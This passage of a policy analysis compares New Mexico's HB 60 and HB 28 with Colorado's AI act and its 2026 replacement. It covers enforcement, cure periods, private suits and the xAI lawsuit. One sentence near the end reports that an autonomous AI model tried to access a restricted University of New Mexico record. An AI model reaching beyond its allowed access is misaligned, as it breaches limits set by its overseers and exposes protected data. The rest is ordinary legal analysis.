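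In both texts, the defense applies only in actions brought by the state. A consumer could therefore still have sued a New Mexico landlord who had fixed a violation, though the judge might have had little left to order.

### The substitute's shrinking defense

The substitute was more lenient at first and much stricter later. Before the department of justice issued its rules, it would have had to send a company a notice describing the violation and how to cure it. The company would then have had ninety days to show that it had cured the violation.

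For one year after the rules came out, a company could use an affirmative defense if it met all five of these conditions:

1. It discovered the violation through adversarial testing, simulated attacks known as "red teaming", or an internal review.
2. It reported the violation to the department and cured it within seven days of the violation.
3. It complied with a risk management framework that the department had designated.
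4. The deployer depended on the developer's documentation to resolve the violation, and had followed the bill's rules for analyzing risks and disclosing that dependence in its impact assessment.
5. The violation was inadvertent, affected fewer than 100 consumers, and was something that reasonable diligence could not have uncovered.

After that year, companies would have had no right to cure and no affirmative defense.

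Hardly any company could have met all five conditions. The seven days run from the violation, so a company that noticed the problem on the eighth day would be too late. The first and fifth conditions are hard to meet together, because the company must have found the violation through testing or review and also prove that reasonable diligence wouldn't have found it. The fourth seems to exclude a deployer that could fix the problem without the developer's documents. The drafters joined the conditions with "and", though perhaps they meant some of them as alternatives.

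A more basic problem is that the cure notice applies only before the department issues its rules, and under the same section the department cannot enforce the act until it issues them. On a strict reading, the department could have sent warnings but not acted on them.

A court might have avoided this result by treating the notice clause as a separate, limited power, since it says the department "may file an action in district court" if the company doesn't cure the violation. The drafters probably meant this, because otherwise the clause would have almost no effect. Alternatively, the department could have sent the notice and then sued under the Unfair Practices Act, since that part of the section doesn't depend on the rules.

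### When each law would have applied

Under the Colorado act as signed, both the duties and their enforcement were to begin on 1 February 2026. The attorney general may write rules but doesn't have to do so before suing.

Both versions of HB 60 would have taken effect on 1 July 2026, with the rules due by 1 January 2027. For up to six months, consumers couldn't have enforced companies' duties, and the department could have enforced them only through one of the uncertain routes above. If the notice clause gave the department an early power to sue, it could have filed its first case on 30 September 2026, 91 days after a company received notice on 1 July. If the rules were issued on the day they were due, the substitute's affirmative defense would have ended at the start of 2028.

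Neither version explains what would happen if the department missed its deadline. Consumer suits also had to wait for the rules, so a delay could have held them up along with the department's own cases. Funding might also have been a problem. Mendez noted that the bill didn't address how to pay for writing and enforcing the rules, and suggested that the department could request the money in its fiscal year 2027 budget. Hilla expected the cost to the attorney general to be "indeterminate but minimal".

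### An applicant refused without notice

The landlord with 30 employees and 400 applicants would have had to give notice under all three texts. Suppose the landlord tells none of the applicants about the vendor's score and then rejects one because of it.

In Colorado, the rejected applicant has a right to an explanation and an appeal but can't sue under the act. The applicant can complain to the attorney general but depends on that office to enforce those rights. If the attorney general sues, the landlord can't rely on the presumption because it skipped a required notice. The landlord could still use the affirmative defense if, for example, it found the omission in an internal review, began notifying applicants and otherwise followed a recognized framework.

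Under the introduced bill, once the rules existed, the applicant could have asked a judge to order the landlord to provide the explanation, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal. The landlord might have had to pay the applicant's lawyer. The applicant could also have sought $100 under the Unfair Practices Act, with the difficulties described above. If the state sued, the landlord would have had a defense much like the one in Colorado's act.

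The substitute would have given the applicant the same right to sue, but treated the landlord differently depending on the date. Before the rules were in place, the landlord could have avoided a state lawsuit by curing the violation within ninety days of a notice. During the following year, its defense would have failed because the omission affected 400 people and because any reasonable check would have found it. After that, it would have had no defense.

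All of this depends on the applicant finding out about the score, but the most likely way to find out is through the notice that the landlord failed to send.

### The argument over private suits

Consumer Reports, which supported HB 60, argued that existing civil rights and consumer laws cover AI, but that cases are hard to bring when opaque systems replace human decision-makers. It praised the bill's "solid enforcement regime". Even without damages, the consumer suit could have helped, because an applicant can prove a missing explanation far more easily than discrimination. A court order to provide the explanation might then produce evidence for a separate discrimination case.

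Ben Winters's *House Bill 60* (2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, welcomed the bill's "good instruments for desperately needed enforcement". It also said the bill would prohibit systems that cause discrimination, which overstates the bill's duty to use reasonable care. Williams's *H.B. 60, the New Mexico Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), written for EPIC, praised the bill's strong enforcement and said it avoided many of the loopholes in other states' bills.

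These letters mostly endorsed the enforcement provisions as a whole, without explaining why consumers should be able to sue as well as the state. A good reason is that the attorney general can't take every case, especially without new funding. A busy office might well pass over a case in which a single tenant didn't receive a required notice.

Business groups wanted only the state to enforce the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that private rights of action have "a long track record of abuse", particularly against small businesses, and that HB 60 offered too little protection to those acting in good faith. The Chamber gave no examples and didn't mention that the consumer clause excluded damages. That exclusion weakens the objection, since a lawyer can't threaten a landlord with a large award. But a small company may still settle to avoid paying the other side's legal fees, and the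 Unfair Practices Act clause made its potential liability harder to predict.

The Electronic Transactions Association made a better argument, that the state is best placed to handle these cases because the data are collective, and that an individual would struggle to tell how their own data affected an AI system. It also pointed out that neither Colorado's law nor a similar Texas bill let individuals sue. The point about data is persuasive for discrimination claims, which often depend on comparing results across hundreds of applicants. It is much weaker for a missing notice or a refusal to hear an appeal, where the applicant's own experience is enough evidence.

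The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a think tank, later argued more broadly against private suits in state AI laws, which it said critics call "vigilante actions". It said fraudulent, unfair or deceptive uses of AI are already illegal and state officials have the tools to stop them. This doesn't answer Consumer Reports, which agreed that existing laws apply but said people have trouble using them.

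Some critics doubted that lawsuits would work. Higher education officials told Hilla that New Mexicans might not know when a system had discriminated against them, even with the required disclosures, and that an investigation might not reveal how the system reached its result. Rumman Chowdhury, then the U.S. State Department's AI envoy, worried that lawsuits are too slow and expensive to be an effective enforcement tool, according to the Associated Press article that CBS News published. Chowdhury preferred that accredited, independent organizations test systems for bias, which neither Colorado's act nor HB 60 required.

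## Which parts of the shared design survived in the 2026 bills

In 2026 both states took up much shorter bills. Colorado enacted Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed the Colorado act before any of its duties took effect. In New Mexico, Chandler introduced House Bill 28, which did not pass. Both bills dropped the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments but kept the parts a rejected applicant would deal with directly, from the notice that software is involved to the appeal to a human. They still differed on whether that applicant could sue.

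| | Colorado act and both versions of HB 60 | SB 26-189 (Colorado, enacted) | HB 28 (New Mexico, died) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, by deployers | None | None |
| Notice | Before the decision | Before the decision; a posted notice is enough | Before the decision |
| Explanation | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, the data | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days; data sources on request | Reasons, the system's role, the data |
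| Correction | Wrong personal data | Wrong personal data, but not scores | Wrong data |
| Human appeal | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable | Yes |
| Who may sue | Colorado: attorney general. HB 60: state and consumers | Attorney general | State and consumers |

### Colorado's delays and the xAI lawsuit

Senate Bill 25-318, which would have narrowed the Colorado act, failed in May 2025. Lawmakers couldn't agree on a rewrite at a special session that August. They instead delayed the act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted.

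xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act on 9 April 2026. According to the National Law Review, it argued that the rules on algorithmic discrimination would make developers rework their models' outputs to suit the state's views. It relied on the First Amendment, due process, equal protection and the constitutional limits on state interference with interstate commerce. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that both objected to "state-enforced orthodoxy" on diversity, because the act restricted discrimination but allowed companies to use AI to promote diversity.

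Enforcement stopped on 27 April, when the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) granted a joint request to pause xAI's case without deciding whether the act was constitutional. The order bars the attorney general, Phil Weiser, from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to fourteen days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case continues. It also covers any replacement enacted in the 2026 session, so it applies to SB 26-189.

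### What SB 26-189 kept and dropped

Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, four days after the court order, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from then on. The 2024 act therefore never took effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) noted. Rodriguez was again a lead sponsor, and Titone also sponsored it.

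Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, and no longer uses the terms "high-risk" and "substantial factor". The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The 2024 test also covered outputs that merely could have changed the outcome. A tenant-screening score that a landlord relies on would count under both tests. The new list of decisions leaves out legal services but keeps essential government services, which HB 60 had omitted. Health care providers covered by federal privacy law are exempt from most of the duties, except for employment decisions.

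The 2026 bills drop most of the preventive duties. Deployers no longer need a risk management policy or an impact assessment, and companies don't have to report discrimination to the attorney general. The bills also drop the rebuttable presumption and the affirmative defense. Few of the duties waived by the small-deployer exemption remain, and the bills remove that exemption too, so a landlord with 30 employees has the same duties as one with 3,000.

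Developers must still tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limits, material updates and, "to the extent known", categories of training data. This is far less than HB 60's nine-item data summary.

For a renter refused because of a stranger's eviction record, the procedure resembles the 2024 act's but is weaker in places. The landlord can give notice through a prominent link on the application page. After refusing the renter, the landlord has thirty days to describe the decision and the score's role in it, but the renter has to ask for the sources of the data. The renter can have the eviction record corrected, but the law doesn't require anyone to correct the score, which makes the human review important. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision and not simply default to the software's output, which is a more demanding standard than in the 2024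 act. But the landlord only has to offer the review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a landlord with hundreds of applicants could argue that it isn't.

SB 26-189 also addresses discrimination after it happens. If a renter sues under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, complying with SB 26-189 is no defense, and the court must divide fault between the landlord and the software developer. The developer is liable only if the landlord used the system as the developer intended. Neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, except that a developer may do so when a customer misuses its product.

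Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the law creates no new private right of action, so a renter still can't sue over a missing notice. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company gets sixty days to fix it, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This right to cure expires on 1 January 2030.

### The Colorado rules and lawsuit in late 2026

The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review by 1 January 2027. His department issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about the tight schedule and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

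Crenshaw (2026) set out the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objections in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The department had said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber replied that this doesn't bind future enforcement. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between final rules and the first obligations, or else a grace period or staged deadlines. It also wanted an analysis of compliance costs and a narrower presumption about when software materially influences a decision. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, urged the department to strengthen the rules.

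xAI's lawsuit was still pending in October, as Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported. The company has twenty-eight days after the final rules to ask for an injunction. Bloomberg Government reported that passing a replacement law could also start that clock, but the court order mentions only the rules. If Weiser adopts them on 1 January, xAI can wait until 29 January to file.

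The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could delay the law's start, but the existing order doesn't delay it. Companies will owe the new duties from 1 January, but unless the order changes, the attorney general can never penalize violations that happen before the cutoff.

It is unclear how much of xAI's case can survive, since the discrimination rules it challenged are gone. The company may amend its complaint. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new administration proposal still used the repealed act as a specific example.

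### Chandler's shorter bill

Chandler announced at an AI summit in Albuquerque on 1 December 2025 that she planned to bring back a pared-down HB 60 focused on transparency, according to KANW's *New Mexico lawmakers plan push for AI regulation* (2025). She described HB 60 as a large bill about algorithms and said that certain forces had mobilized to kill it, later explaining that she meant "Big Tech". She also wanted chatbots to remind people, especially the young, that they were talking to a machine.

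HB 28, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, followed that plan. BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor, and according to its summary, the bill kept HB 60's sequence of notice, explanation, correction and human appeal.

Chandler's HB 28 appears from its title to be much narrower than HB 60. It doesn't mention documentation of systems, disclosure of discrimination risks and incidents, risk management policies or impact assessments, all of which were listed in the title of the committee substitute for HB 60. Chandler kept the consumer suit for an injunction or declaratory relief, although business groups had attacked that part of HB 60 especially hard. She also kept the unfair-practice label, which leaves some of the uncertainty about damages.

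HB 28 defined AI more broadly than the substitute had. Its definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs (quoted in Lopez, 2026, *Policy Approaches and Risk Management for Artificial Intelligence*). The wording is close to that of the Colorado act and the introduced bill, and it leaves out the substitute's test of whether a developer markets a product as AI. It also resembles the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition, which Virginia legislator Michelle Lopes Maldonado had recommended at the December summit.

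The main addition was a rule for "companion products", software designed for long-term, personalized conversations. It would have required telling users at the start of each interaction that they were talking to an AI, and barred the product from presenting itself as human. Colorado put its chatbot rules in a separate 2026 law, House Bill 26-1263. In New Mexico, Art De La Cruz and Andrea Romero, one of HB 60's sponsors, also proposed a separate Chatbot Safety Act. It dealt with risks to children's and teenagers' mental health, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *New Mexico bill could regulate AI chatbots to protect children, teens*.

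### How HB 28 died, and the 2027 session

HB 28 did not get as far as HB 60. BillTrack50 lists it as introduced on 20 January 2026, last acted on the next day, and dead on 19 February, when the session ended. The last action is "postponed indefinitely", probably the same end-of-session label that trackers gave HB 60. Nothing in the record suggests that a committee voted on the bill.

The legislative calendar was a large obstacle for HB 28. In even-numbered years, New Mexico's legislature meets for only thirty days and mainly considers budget bills and bills the governor has requested by special message, according to Stateside's *2026 New Mexico Legislative Session Wrap Up* (2026). HB 28 was not a budget bill, so it would ordinarily have needed such a message. It is unclear whether the governor sent one.

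The 2027 session will be longer, and in July 2025 most members of an interim technology committee said they would work toward an AI plan for it, according to DeDios (2025), in *Lawmakers debate how, and if, to regulate AI*. Senator William Soules doubted that the state should regulate AI at all. If it did, he would rather it fund an agency that could adapt quickly than pass a "super long technical bill" that would soon be out of date. Chandler replied that states had to act because the federal government probably wouldn't.

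Chandler has since said that AI regulation will remain a priority, according to the legal reference chapter *New Mexico*. It is unclear whether she will revive HB 28 or return to something closer to HB 60. Other proposals may compete for attention. In October 2026, the attorney general and a Santa Fe lawmaker proposed AI safety measures after an autonomous AI model tried to access a restricted University of New Mexico record, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *AG, Santa Fe lawmaker pitch AI safety measures after UNM breach* (2026).

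Lopez, who directs the state's broadband office, told the Courts, Corrections and Justice Committee in August 2026 that the federal government had not yet issued guidance on $280 million for the office. The guidance stems from President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, so a legislator who supports a new AI bill may also have to explain why it is worth risking that money.

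### Connecticut and the working group

Maroney's bill passed the Connecticut Senate again in 2025 and again died in the House. Connecticut later enacted an AI law, the CART Act, and its first duties began on 1 October 2026, Mills reported. Among other things, employers that file federal layoff notices must disclose whether AI contributed to the layoffs. Maroney's working group had hoped for similar bills in at least a dozen states, but its template did not spread as planned. At the December 2025 summit, Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures said few states had passed comprehensive AI consumer protection laws and many had turned to narrower subjects such as health care. Maldonado said her attempt at a comprehensive law in Virginia had failed because lawmakers differed too much in their understanding of AI and their comfort with regulating it.

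### Why Colorado and New Mexico retreated

One explanation is that the 2024 model put too heavy a burden on businesses. The law firm Taft, in *Colorado Act Legislation*, described SB 26-189 as the result of years of negotiation between consumer advocates and those worried about the act's costs. Many in the technology industry had said the act would lead companies to avoid Colorado. Polis had doubts from the start, and in March 2026 he released a framework that replaced bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with transparency notices. Bloomberg Government reported that, according to his office, both industry and consumer advocates broadly supported the framework. CBS News described support for the final bill as broad and bipartisan.

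PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argued that the state had shifted its focus from the technology to the outcomes it produces. On this view, Colorado kept the useful part of its law. The clauses dividing fault in discrimination cases partly support that argument. But they matter only after a renter suspects discrimination and brings a case, while the old duties would have made companies look for discrimination first.

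The other explanation is that industry pressure stripped out the protections. Chandler's account of HB 60 states this most clearly, and several trade groups did write against the bill, as she described. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), Colorado's new law "eliminates the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination". xAI had challenged this duty in court, but its lawsuit can't have started the rewrite, because Polis published his framework in March and xAI didn't sue until April. The lawsuit may have made legislators more willing to finish the rewrite.

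The evidence for lobbying pressure is stronger than the evidence that the model was unworkable. Since the Colorado act never took effect, its opponents could only predict its costs, and nobody found out whether impact assessments would have caught discriminatory systems. Business groups also kept asking for more time and narrower rules under the much lighter SB 26-189. Still, some of the practical objections to HB 60 came from people who weren't selling AI products. New Mexico's courts expected to need more staff, and education analysts worried about students and teachers. Lobbying also doesn't fully explain Chandler's changes in HB 28, because she dropped the assessments but kept the lawsuits.
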